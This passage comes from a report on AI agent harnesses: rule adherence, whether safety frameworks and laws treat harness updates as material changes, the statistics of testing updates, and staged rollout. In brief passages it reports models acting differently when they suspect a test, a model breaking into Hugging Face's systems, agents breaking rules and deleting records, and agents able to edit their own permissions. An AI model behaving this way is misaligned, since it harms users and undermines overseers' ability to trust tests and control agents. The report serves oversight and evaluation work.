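| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 0.76 | 0.34 |

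Each model completed more work in its own maker's harness. The Claude models also broke fewer rules in their maker's harness, but GPT-5.4 broke more in Codex, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the much larger number of actions it took there. A team that switched GPT-5.4 to Codex because of the completion scores would have made the model less safe.

The study's overall score combines these measures:

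overall score = adherence × (0.7 × completion + 0.15 × validity of actions + 0.15 × stability under disruption)

The formula multiplies the rest of the score by adherence, so an agent can't make up for broken rules by finishing more tasks. The best overall score is low, though the paper gives two figures for it: 0.32 in the text and 0.41 in the results, for Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw. The formula also gives 0.41. Like most research on harnesses, the study compares different products rather than successive versions of one.

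Agents in teams mostly followed the rules on whom they could contact, scoring 0.84, but did worse on what they shared, scoring 0.58. This makes sense, because a harness can check a recipient against a list, but a person or model has to read the message to judge its contents. The finding is relevant to another of Anthropic's changes of 16 October, which made forks available by default in the desktop app, VS Code and scripted runs. A fork inherits the developer's instruction to leave the billing folder alone, which an ordinary subagent might never receive. It also inherits any password or customer record that has appeared in the conversation, even if its task doesn't require it.

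## What safety policies and laws count as a material change

Anthropic made forks available by default in an ordinary release, with no new model. Whether such a change requires a new risk assessment or report depends on what the relevant policy or law counts as a material change. Companies and legislators wrote these documents mainly with models in mind, but several contain phrases about tools, integrations or human oversight that could also cover a harness update.

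Three hypothetical updates that leave the model unchanged are useful tests of those phrases. The first changes the permission default so that new sessions start with a classifier approving actions instead of the user. The second makes the agent automatically push every commit to the team's server. The third removes the label and the scan from subagent reports, so an orchestrator accepts "tests pass" without a check.

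These documents concern very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets a lower threshold that includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Replit's deletion of about 2,400 records falls far below both thresholds. A harness update that only made such accidents more common would probably not count as a material change.

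### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Under the newer framework, OpenAI documents its risk assessment of each covered model in a Model Report. For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI will reassess the risk and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its basis for accepting that risk. OpenAI's examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, a serious incident, and a case where the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". Codex is one of those systems, and its harness integrates the model into it, so a harness change alone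 can trigger a new assessment.

A company that ships an update without measuring its effect on safety will seldom have "reasonable grounds" to believe that the risk has grown. OpenAI also describes lighter tests that could supply the evidence, for use when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risk has changed. But it says only that it "may from time to time" run them, and its examples don't include an updated harness.

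Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one. A looser permission rule could fall under this exception, because it changes what an agent may do without asking but leaves the model's capabilities the same. The exception usefully compares the model with its state at the last report instead of the previous release, so small gains in capability add up.

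In both frameworks, OpenAI acknowledges that a better harness can draw more capability out of the same weights. It therefore treats any single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. It allows for this by adding safety margins and watching for better techniques, but doesn't commit to a new assessment each time a harness improves.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has wider triggers. It covers any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks. Its examples include agentic systems that substantially advance the capability frontier, even if only staff use them. Another example is a change in deployment conditions, such as "significant new features", that makes the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable".

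Automatic pushing could be a significant new feature, but its effect on the safeguards report would depend on the report's argument. OpenAI's list of possible safety claims includes one that a model can't cause harm because of "system design and restricted permissions". If OpenAI's argument for a Codex model relied on a sandbox with no network access, that premise would no longer hold, because a push needs the network. If the argument relied on the model's refusals and on monitoring of user accounts, the feature might not affect it. Outsiders may be unable to tell which argument OpenAI used, because it can summarise or redact what it publishes. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, decides ambiguous cases.

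OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from the same day, describes two events that had concerned the company. One of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its forthcoming model Astra showed signs of reaching the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI still used the existing version of the framework on 1 September to classify Astra as Critical, and it doesn't appear to have published a successor.

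OpenAI has meanwhile introduced requirements outside the framework. Constantin reports that since 7 August it has applied a new form of monitoring to all use of Astra that involves tools. This rule depends partly on the harness, so giving Astra its first tool would trigger the monitoring even if the weights did not change.

### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post. The review covers the safeguards as well as the model.

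During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Letting staff use the model is a much bigger step, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Before taking this step, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend and how easily they can monitor it. Some tests replay records of staff work in Codex. The company also installs the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public, and in principle requires staff who use Codex to use Auto-review.

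Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety evaluations, tests its frontier models with automated attacks, and publishes the results in a system card. Outside testers also examine the most capable models. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at any stage, and a board committee oversees them.

The reviews depend on who uses a model and where. Updating the harness of a model that is already public doesn't move the model to another stage, so the update would not need a new review for that reason. But some safeguards are part of the harness. If OpenAI weakened Auto-review after approving a model for staff use, the approval would partly depend on a safeguard that no longer existed in that form. The replay tests have a similar limitation because their records come from agents working in the Codex harness of the time.

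OpenAI also wants structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) presents a safety case as the ideal. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that releasing a system is safe enough "in a given context". A harness update involves no training run, so it would not trigger OpenAI's planned requirement. But a released agent's tools and permissions are part of its context, so an argument about the old harness may not hold for the new one.

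### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic reviews catastrophic risk largely on a schedule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on 8 July, relies mainly on Risk Reports. When Anthropic introduced version 3 in February, it planned to publish a report every three to six months.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes two cases in which a report gets extra oversight. The board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report if the decision to go ahead relies partly on marginal risk, which is the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other companies already create. An outside party reviews a report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic judges that it has redacted the report significantly. Neither condition depends on whether the harness has changed.

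A Risk Report can cover more than the model. In the first one under version 3, Anthropic assessed its "AI systems" in light of both their capabilities and its measures for reducing risk. If a permission classifier were one of those measures, a change to it would belong in the next report. It is unclear whether the change could also make that report due sooner. If it couldn't, Anthropic might ship a risky default the day after one report and not have to discuss it until the next, up to six months later.

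Google DeepMind built version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which "frontier AI models or systems" may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the evaluation group METR, quotes this version. When capability tests reach an alert threshold, a response plan goes to bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council for approval, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*.

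The word "systems" could cover a harness that makes a model more capable. It is less helpful when a harness update removes a safeguard, because the levels already assume that no safeguards exist. Removing an approval prompt therefore can't push a model across one of these levels, but it could undermine the safety case that Google DeepMind prepares once a model has crossed one. The company said in September 2025 that it reviews these cases before external launches and, for some risks, before large-scale internal deployments. It is unclear whether a new default in a product already on sale counts as either.

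### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains the wording that best fits a harness update. Developers of the most powerful models can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's rule on updating Model Reports comes from Measure 7.6 of the code's safety chapter, whose examples are broader than OpenAI's.

The Code may require a signatory to update its report because of a material change in the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances". Propensities are the model's tendencies, and affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do. The Code gives "access to additional tools" as one possible cause of such a change. It also covers material changes in how people use the model or integrate it into AI systems. An appendix lists the level of human oversight among the possible sources of systemic risk, so the new permission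 default is a good candidate for a material change.

The difference in wording also affects the six-month update. The Code lets a company skip it if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances are all unchanged, while OpenAI mentions only capabilities. An update that let an agent act with less human oversight could therefore qualify for OpenAI's exception but not the Code's. OpenAI describes its framework as a public summary, so it may apply all three criteria internally.

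A harness update counts as a material change only if it undermines the company's reason for accepting a systemic risk, and most new tools won't do that. The deadline for the assessment is also uncertain. If a deliberate change to a model triggers an assessment, the company has to finish it before the change reaches the market. But a company could argue that a new permission default changes the product rather than the model, and that it can therefore ship the change first and assess it afterwards.

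### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, including any later fine-tuning. A harness update involves no training, so on the most natural reading it doesn't modify the model.

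SB 53 gives large developers some discretion, because it requires them to describe how they decide when a model is "substantially modified". OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the Frontier Governance Framework, doesn't define the phrase, and its conditions for updating a report apply only to models under the EU AI Act. SB 53's rule on risk thresholds is also about models. As quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it requires large developers to describe how they determine whether a frontier model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

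The provisions on internal use may cover more. A large developer must explain how it reviews risks before deciding to use a frontier model "extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. If a developer let its own agents push code without approval and assessed the risk, the next summary should include the result. This reporting duty doesn't by itself require a new assessment after each harness update.

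Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Because the two laws are similar, a harness update alone probably would not require a new public report in New York either. But regulators have not yet enforced the act, and how it applies to harnesses remains unclear.

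### The three updates compared

The table gives the most likely reading of each document for a model that is already in public use. "Probably not" means the wording suggests that no new assessment or report is required, though a company could still choose to complete one.

| Document | New permission default | Automatic pushing | Subagent report accepted unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Unclear: depends on whether OpenAI believes systemic risk has materially increased | Unclear: same condition | Unclear: same condition, but harder to show |
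| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Unclear: yes if the safeguards report relies on human approval | Unclear: yes if it relies on blocked network access | Unclear: yes if it relies on checks between agents |
| OpenAI's November stage reviews | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Unclear: may have to wait for the next scheduled report | Unclear: same | Unclear: same |
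| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Probably not, unless a safety case relies on human approval | Probably not | Probably not |
| EU Code of Practice | Unclear: a good candidate, because human oversight falls | Unclear: may count as an additional tool | Unclear: a weaker candidate |
| California's SB 53 (public report) | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Unclear, probably as in California | Unclear, probably as in California | Unclear, probably as in California |

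None of the three changes is definitely material under any of the documents. The new permission default is the most likely to count, because it visibly replaces a human decision and several documents mention human oversight. The unchecked subagent report could lead an orchestrator to deploy untested code, but it is the least likely to count because few people outside the company would notice the change and it adds no tool or feature that a reviewer could point to.

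The main danger of automatic pushing is that it makes mistakes harder to undo, and none of the triggers mentions this. OpenAI considers whether a harm is "irremediable" when it chooses which broad categories of risk to track, but not when it decides whether a changed deployment needs a new review.

### The case for reviewing models

There are good reasons to make the model the main unit of review. The abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as knowledge of virology or skill at finding security flaws, sit largely in the model's weights, and rewording a tool description can't add them. Harness releases are also too frequent for each to get a full risk assessment. At the rate Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted, Codex would have about 320 in six months.

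A company can also make one assessment cover many harnesses by testing the model in a very strong one. OpenAI says it tests with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best harnesses available. If the test harness is at least as strong as the one in the product, then:

capability in the product ≤ capability in the test

If a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack under these conditions, a change to the product's search tool is very unlikely to enable one. The test then gives an upper limit on what the model can do with weaker harnesses. OpenAI describes its tests as a lower bound, which is compatible with this because it refers to stronger harnesses that somebody might build later.

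Even judgements about capability involve some assumptions about the harness. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". Once a model has reached that level, another capability test tells someone reviewing a harness update little. The reviewer instead needs to check which tools and access the update provides, and whether the safeguards still work.

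### What model review leaves out

The inequality concerns what a model can do. It doesn't limit how often the model will do harm, and that rate may be higher in an ordinary product than in the test. DrugAgent, for example, made GPT-5.2 far more likely to answer harmful chemistry requests. A capability test on a version that almost never refuses would show that the model could produce such answers, but not that one harness had made them common. To find that out, a company would have to test its safeguards in that harness.

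OpenAI has found failures that its pre-deployment tests missed. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access after seeing new kinds of failure, then used those failures to design new evaluations. This case involved a new model, but a harness can also lengthen an agent's sessions, for example by discouraging it from stopping to ask questions.

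Triggers based on capability also fail when a company misjudges what its model can do. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. A reviewer who exempts a harness update because the model seems too weak to cause serious harm could make the same mistake.

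Finally, these rules apply to companies that develop models, but many harnesses come from other companies. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a frontier model or begun to. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as its provider only if the modification uses substantial training compute (as a guide, one third of the original amount), and building a harness uses none. Anomaly could therefore make OpenCode push every commit automatically, with no runtime sandbox to limit the damage from a mistake, and none of these documents would require Anomaly to assess the risk.

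## Evaluating an update before release

A harness maker can learn whether an update is safe only by testing it. Suppose an update to a coding agent contains two changes. One rewrites the code that applies permission rules, and the other adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the agent to stop less often for clarifying questions. An engineer can check most of the first change with ordinary code tests, because a program that applies a rule should give the same answer every time. The model's response to the new sentence can vary from one run to the next, so the engineer has to run the agent many times to measure the effect of the second change.

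### What code tests can settle

Joshi sets out a method based on invariants, which are statements that must hold in every run. Most of Joshi's 83 invariants come from building a desktop harness called Crewroom. One is that the harness applies deny rules before it consults the permission mode, a hook, a permission classifier or the user. To test this, an engineer lists every combination of rule, mode, hook answer and classifier warning, and checks that the strictest refusal takes effect each time. A script can replace the model and send whatever tool requests the engineer wants to try.

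Crewroom failed this test. It met 11 of the 30 items on Joshi's checklist and failed 14; Joshi did not test the other five. Even a deny rule that overrides every other rule blocks only the commands the harness recognises. A shell command can hide another command inside a variable or a wrapper, so the tests should include disguised versions of each forbidden command.

Engineers also need to know whether their tests would detect a mistake. Joshi records everything Crewroom does in a set of scripted scenarios, then plants one-line errors in a throwaway copy, such as a retry limit that is off by one. If the recordings still match, a scenario is missing. When Joshi swapped the order of two tool results, 20 recordings changed. The set takes about four minutes to run, so a company could run tests like these on every release, even with ten releases a week.

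Scripted tests can't show how a real model tends to behave. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that every regression they traced in Qwen Code had passed the project's automated checks. The table lists some typical questions and the kind of test that suits each.

| Question about the update | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Does a deny rule override every permission mode? | Code test of every combination |
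| Do the user's standing rules return after compaction? | Code test with a deliberately bad summary |
| Can the agent edit its own permission file? | Code test of every tool in every mode |
| Does the classifier still block the same dangerous commands? | Repeated verdicts on a fixed set of commands |
| Does the agent respect a vague limit, such as "clean up old branches"? | Repeated runs with the real model |

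### Comparing two versions

For the last kind of question, the engineer runs the old and new harness on the same tasks with the same version of the model. Each run starts from an identical copy of the project. The engineer alternates between the two harnesses so that a slow network or a faulty outside service affects both. The engineer also repeats each task, because a single run may succeed by chance.

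A company should compare an update with the last version that passed a full evaluation, which may not be the previous release. If it compares each release only with the one before and allows a one-point drop each time, the score could fall ten points over ten releases without any release failing a test.

Safety, quality and token use need separate scores. Qwen Code 0.3.0 resolved 33% of tasks, up from 26% for version 0.2.3, but used 131% more tokens per task. A combined score would hide this trade-off. Token use is also best compared task by task, because failed tasks used about 2.7 times as many tokens as successful ones. Otherwise, a version that attempts more of the hard tasks can look wasteful.

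The safety score should count harmful actions, and the quality score should include ordinary work that a new safeguard might block. Joshi describes a change that hid files containing credentials from agents. The change passed a security review but also stopped agents from reading settings files that some projects needed. Joshi now recommends running a fixed set of ordinary tasks after every security change.

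### How many tasks are enough

Suppose the old version completes 70% of tasks and the engineer wants to detect a fall to 67%, about the size of the regression Anthropic found in April 2026. By convention, the test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. If each version gets its own random sample of tasks, the number required is:

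tasks per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760

The value 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate, and 0.84 comes from the power. The second bracket measures the random variation in the two samples.

Much of that variation disappears if both versions attempt the same tasks, since neither can then draw an easier set. Only the tasks with different outcomes provide information about which version is better. Suppose 10% of outcomes change, with 6.5% of tasks going from success to failure and 3.5% going the other way. The requirement is then much smaller:

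tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 870

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends comparing models question by question. Models with similar overall scores tend to get the same questions right, so pairing their results this way can reveal differences several times smaller than comparing overall scores can.

The 10% figure may be too low for agents. Rerunning the same Qwen Code release changed 12.3% of outcomes. With that much noise, the engineer would need about 1,070 tasks, and more if the update itself changed additional outcomes.

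Repeating each task reduces this noise. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), detecting a two-point difference takes about nine complete runs of a benchmark per agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. By the same formula, a three-point difference takes about four. But repeats only make the comparison more precise for those tasks, so an engineer who wants to know how the versions compare on other tasks has to add some.

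A test that finds no significant fall doesn't prove that an update is harmless. If the two versions tie on 870 paired tasks and 10% of outcomes change, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +2 percentage points, which rules out a three-point fall. A tie on 50 tasks gives an interval of about −9 to +9, which is too wide to rule out the same fall. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a verdict of "inconclusive", alongside pass and fail, for results like this. The company should decide in advance what to do with an inconclusive result, since a team facing a deadline will be tempted to treat it as a pass.

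False alarms also accumulate. A company that tests three releases a week runs 156 comparisons a year. Even if every update were harmless, about eight would show a significant difference at the 5% level, and about four of those would look like regressions.

### Rare harms

A harmful action that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would still affect many people if an agent ran millions of sessions. To show that the true rate is lower than this, the engineer needs enough sessions without a harmful action to make luck an unlikely explanation. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives:

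n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000 sessions

Showing with 95% confidence that harmful actions occur in fewer than one in 10,000 sessions takes about 30,000 test sessions if no harmful action occurs, and about 47,000 if one does. At the same confidence level, 300 clean sessions show only that the rate is below 1%. Detecting that an update has doubled the rate from one to two in 10,000 would take about 235,000 sessions per version with independent samples.

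An engineer can avoid some of this work by testing dangerous situations directly. For example, about 250 dangerous commands per version would be enough to detect a rise in the permission classifier's miss rate from 11% to 20%. Such a test can show that a safeguard has become weaker, but estimating how much harm users will suffer requires sessions that resemble ordinary use.

### What testing every release would cost

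Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run with a leading model costs $5 to $15. The table applies that range to a company that ships three releases a week.

| Test | Runs per release | Cost per release | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 870 paired tasks, both versions | 1,740 | $8,700–26,100 | $26,100–78,300 |
| 3,760 independent tasks per version | 7,520 | $37,600–112,800 | $112,800–338,400 |
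| 30,000 sessions for a rare harm | 30,000 | $150,000–450,000 | $450,000–1,350,000 |

These figures depend heavily on the model and the length of the tasks. Bhardwaj's experiments used 7,605 short runs that cost $227 in total, about three cents each. At that price, the 30,000 sessions would cost about $900, but short, simple runs would miss failures that appear late in a long job.

Several methods can reduce the cost of evaluation. A company can save the old version's results and reuse them for as long as the model and the test environment stay the same. It can also evaluate a week's changes together and look for the cause only if the combined version does worse. A third method is sequential testing, which checks the evidence after each run and stops once it crosses a limit. Bhardwaj reports that this cut the number of runs by 78%. The limit has to be set beforehand, because someone who keeps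 checking an ordinary test will eventually see the result they want.

Bhardwaj also compares "behavioural fingerprints", which summarise features of a run such as its pattern of tool use. In his experiments, these detected 86% of regressions in a setting where pass-or-fail results detected none. Fingerprints are an inexpensive way to flag changes in behaviour, but someone must still judge whether the new behaviour is worse.

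A large AI company could probably afford the paired comparison for each weekly stable release, but a small open-source project probably couldn't. Few companies would pay for 30,000 long sessions before every update. Ben Sghaier and colleagues suggest that cost is a likely reason harness projects don't include benchmark runs in their automated checks.

### Prompt lines and combinations of changes

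If the new version does worse, the engineer has to find the change responsible. For a prompt, the most direct method is the line-by-line ablation that Anthropic used to find the harmful length limits in Claude Code's prompt. For a 40-line prompt, however, comparing the full version with 40 versions that each omit one line on 870 tasks would take 35,670 runs, or roughly $180,000 to $535,000 at Bhardwaj's higher prices. Removing lines in blocks and splitting up only the blocks that make a difference would cost less.

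Ablation can make a useful line look unnecessary. Suppose one line forbids force-pushes and another tells the agent to ask before any destructive Git command. Removing either may not change the test results because the other still protects the user, so an engineer might conclude that both can go. A line about a rare danger will also seem useless if none of the test tasks involves that danger. Engineers should therefore be cautious about using ablation results to justify deleting safety instructions.

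To find out whether two changes affect each other, an engineer needs four versions of the harness: one with neither change, one with each change alone and one with both. The interaction is:

interaction = (both − B alone) − (A alone − neither)

If the result is zero, change A has the same effect with or without change B. With independent samples, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs in total as detecting a simple difference of the same size. Ten changes also form 45 pairs, so testing every pair is rarely practical. A more realistic plan is to test the complete release as users will receive it, and separately test pairs that affect the same permissions or data. In the banking example from Zhang and colleagues, this would mean testing the new group member and the new account together.

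Engineers can also test these evaluations by planting faults in the agent. Bhardwaj defines deliberate changes to an agent's prompt, tools, model and context for this purpose. For example, an engineer could delete the instruction to respect the user's limits and see whether the safety score falls. If it doesn't, the evaluation is unlikely to detect a subtler mistake in a real update.

### Held-out tasks

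Engineers who keep adjusting a harness until it does well on certain tasks may only be fitting it to those tasks. They therefore need to test the update on held-out tasks, which nobody has used to develop it. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, measured the difference this makes by having models adjust the harness in place of engineers.

Each model wrote a harness for playing unfamiliar puzzle games, saw how it performed on five of them, and revised it twice. The researchers then tested every version on 20 held-out games. Across 27 harnesses, the two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the five development games but by only 2.8 on the held-out games. The confidence interval for the held-out gain ran from −1.4 to 7.4, so the true average effect could be zero. Fifteen harnesses improved on the held-out games and 12 got worse.

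Some of those changes were probably noise. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one finished harness ten times on the same games, its scores had a standard deviation of four points. But repeated runs confirmed one large gain and one large loss. In another case, a model's revisions cut the cost per game from $31 to $7 but lowered the score from 44 to 22, a loss that a review of cost alone would have missed.

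The models could have kept the old harness, but all 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines of code. Lehmann and Vahdati then tried choosing whichever version had scored best on the development games. This rule kept the original harness in nine cases and reduced the number that got worse from 12 to five. They devised it after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test, but it suggests that a model that is good at writing updates also needs a separate check on whether to install them.

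### Harnesses that rewrite themselves

That check becomes more important when an agent revises its own harness during normal use, because the change might take effect before an engineer reviews it. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists improvement without regression as an open problem for such systems. Lehmann and Vahdati cite a benchmark in which one system completed 39 of 40 harness updates while its success on test tasks fell by 14.5 points.

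Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, propose an admission rule for these updates. In each round, the system first settles on a list of candidate harnesses. It then draws new test tasks and runs each candidate and the current harness on all of them. Each result receives a loss between 0 and 1, where a higher number is worse. The system accepts a candidate only if:

average difference in loss + √(2 ln(KT/δ) / m) < 0

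The difference is the candidate's loss minus the current harness's loss, so a negative number means the candidate did better. K is the maximum number of candidates per round, T is the number of rounds, m is the number of tasks and δ is the tolerated chance of any error. The square root is a safety margin. It grows with the number of comparisons because a bad candidate is more likely to pass by chance when more are tested. If the assumptions hold, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that every accepted update is a real improvement.

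With five candidates in each of 50 rounds and a 5% chance of error, the rule would require a candidate tested on 870 tasks to beat the current harness by 14 points. Reducing this margin to three points would take about 18,900 new tasks in every round. Because the rule requires proof of improvement, it would also reject nearly all updates that leave performance unchanged, including useful ones such as a clearer error message.

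Its assumptions are also hard to meet in practice:

- **The tasks must be new and independent.** Running the same task again doesn't count as another task. If the results lead the system to revise a candidate, the revised version needs a new set. Keeping the tasks secret isn't enough, because the results themselves reveal information about them.
- **Future work must resemble past work.** The guarantee covers the average over a mixture of earlier tasks. An accepted update can still make the agent worse at one kind of task, or at something users haven't yet asked it to do.
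- **The model and the scoring must stay fixed.** If the scorer can be wrong by up to two points for each harness, the candidate has to win by a further four.

The rule is a poor way to control rare harms. Suppose a candidate eliminates a harm that occurs in one task in 10,000. The improvement is so small that confirming it with this formula would take more than 1.7 billion tasks. Tighter formulas for rare events would require far fewer, but still too many for an agent that updates itself every day.

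For dangerous actions, firm limits that the agent can't change are more practical. Wei and colleagues keep the final scoring outside the code that the harness may edit, and recommend that an agent never gain the authority to use a new capability just by creating it. An agent could then write a tool for deleting cloud storage, but somebody else would have to grant it permission to run the tool. Ordinary code tests can check this limit. Joshi's test tries to write to the permission file with every file tool and from a sandboxed command line, in every mode, and passes only if every attempt fails.

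### When agents recognise a test

All these evaluations could mislead if agents behave better when they think someone is testing them. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, found some evidence of this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% of the others.

A link between suspicion and refusal doesn't show that suspicion made the model safer, since an obviously dangerous request might increase both. In one episode, a model noted that it was in a simulated test, guessed that it was probably meant to carry out a risky pour, and did so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews similarly mixed results. In one experiment, adding or removing suspicions of being tested from a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly, while another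 found small effects at most.

An agent may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Comparing two versions offers some protection against this, because the suspicion may affect both about equally. But if the agent behaves perfectly in every test, the comparison will not show a real difference between the versions. The update could also affect how easily the agent recognises a test. A good safety score is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one.

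The best way to reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested is to make the tests more realistic. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute compared its test scenarios with its own staff's use of Claude Code. The institute warns that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because people rarely give current models the most dangerous tasks.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new OpenAI model write another. The new model treated the conversation as a possible test about as often as models do in real use. Across several model releases, a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual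 set of difficult prompts. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but the worst was 21 times too low, and overall the forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change.

A company could adapt this method to harness updates by keeping the model the same and changing the software around it. Because each replay needs only one new reply, the company could run tens of thousands. The method is better for testing a reworded prompt than a new tool, since the recorded conversation contains the old harness's tool results and the replay stops after one step. Williams and colleagues left Codex conversations out of their main experiments. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real product.

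Even a perfect replay of past sessions would show only how people used the old version. If an update makes the agent ask fewer questions, users may give it longer jobs or stop watching it, and a fixed set of tasks can't include that change. A company also can't test every configuration, since just ten on-off settings produce 1,024 combinations. The owner of an outside tool can change it the day after the tests run, so the agent may end up using software that didn't exist during testing.

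## Staged release and rollback

Testing can't catch every fault, so some bad harness updates will reach users. The harm depends on how many people receive the update before someone notices the fault and how long the company takes to withdraw it. Engineers who run large online services limit both by releasing a change to a few users first, watching for problems, and keeping a tested way to undo it.

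### How a staged rollout works

Google's guide *Canarying Releases* describes the usual method of applying a change to a small part of the service, called the canary. The rest of the service, the control, keeps the old version, and engineers compare the two over the same period. Comparing the service before and after a change is less reliable, because people may use it differently on a Monday than at the weekend.

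Engineers need separate figures for the canary and the current version. If the canary receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of its requests, the failure rate for the whole service rises by only about one percentage point. That rise could be mistaken for ordinary variation, but the canary's 20% failure rate is obvious when measured separately.

The engineers also decide in advance how large a difference they will accept. If the canary's error rate moves too far from the control's, the release system pauses the rollout and restores the old version, or alerts a person. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a central service that Google built to automate this analysis. Google recommends watching no more than about a dozen measures, because staff start to ignore alarms that often go off for no reason. The first, smallest stage should rely on the clearest signs, such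 as crashes, and later stages can add subtler ones.

A soak period has to last at least as long as one unit of work, which is seconds for a web request but possibly days for an agent session. Anthropic's caching bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so half an hour at limited scale could not have exposed it. Google also advises keeping each piece of work on one version from start to finish, which for an agent means a session and all its subagents. Otherwise a subagent on the old version might report to an orchestrator on the new one, and engineers would struggle to tell which version caused a failure.

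Google strongly advises against running several canaries at once, since their effects can mix. A project that ships ten versions a week could therefore run each canary for only about 17 hours. To run longer canaries, it has to combine changes into fewer releases.

### A fault in one session in 2,000

Suppose an agent handles 100,000 sessions a day, and an update makes it delete a file the user wanted in one session out of every 2,000. If n sessions run on the new version, the chance that the fault occurs at least once is:

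chance = 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ

The table shows the result after one day at each stage. The last column assumes that users report only one fault in five.

| Share of sessions | Sessions in a day | Expected faults | Chance of at least one fault | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 10% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 63% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 50 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

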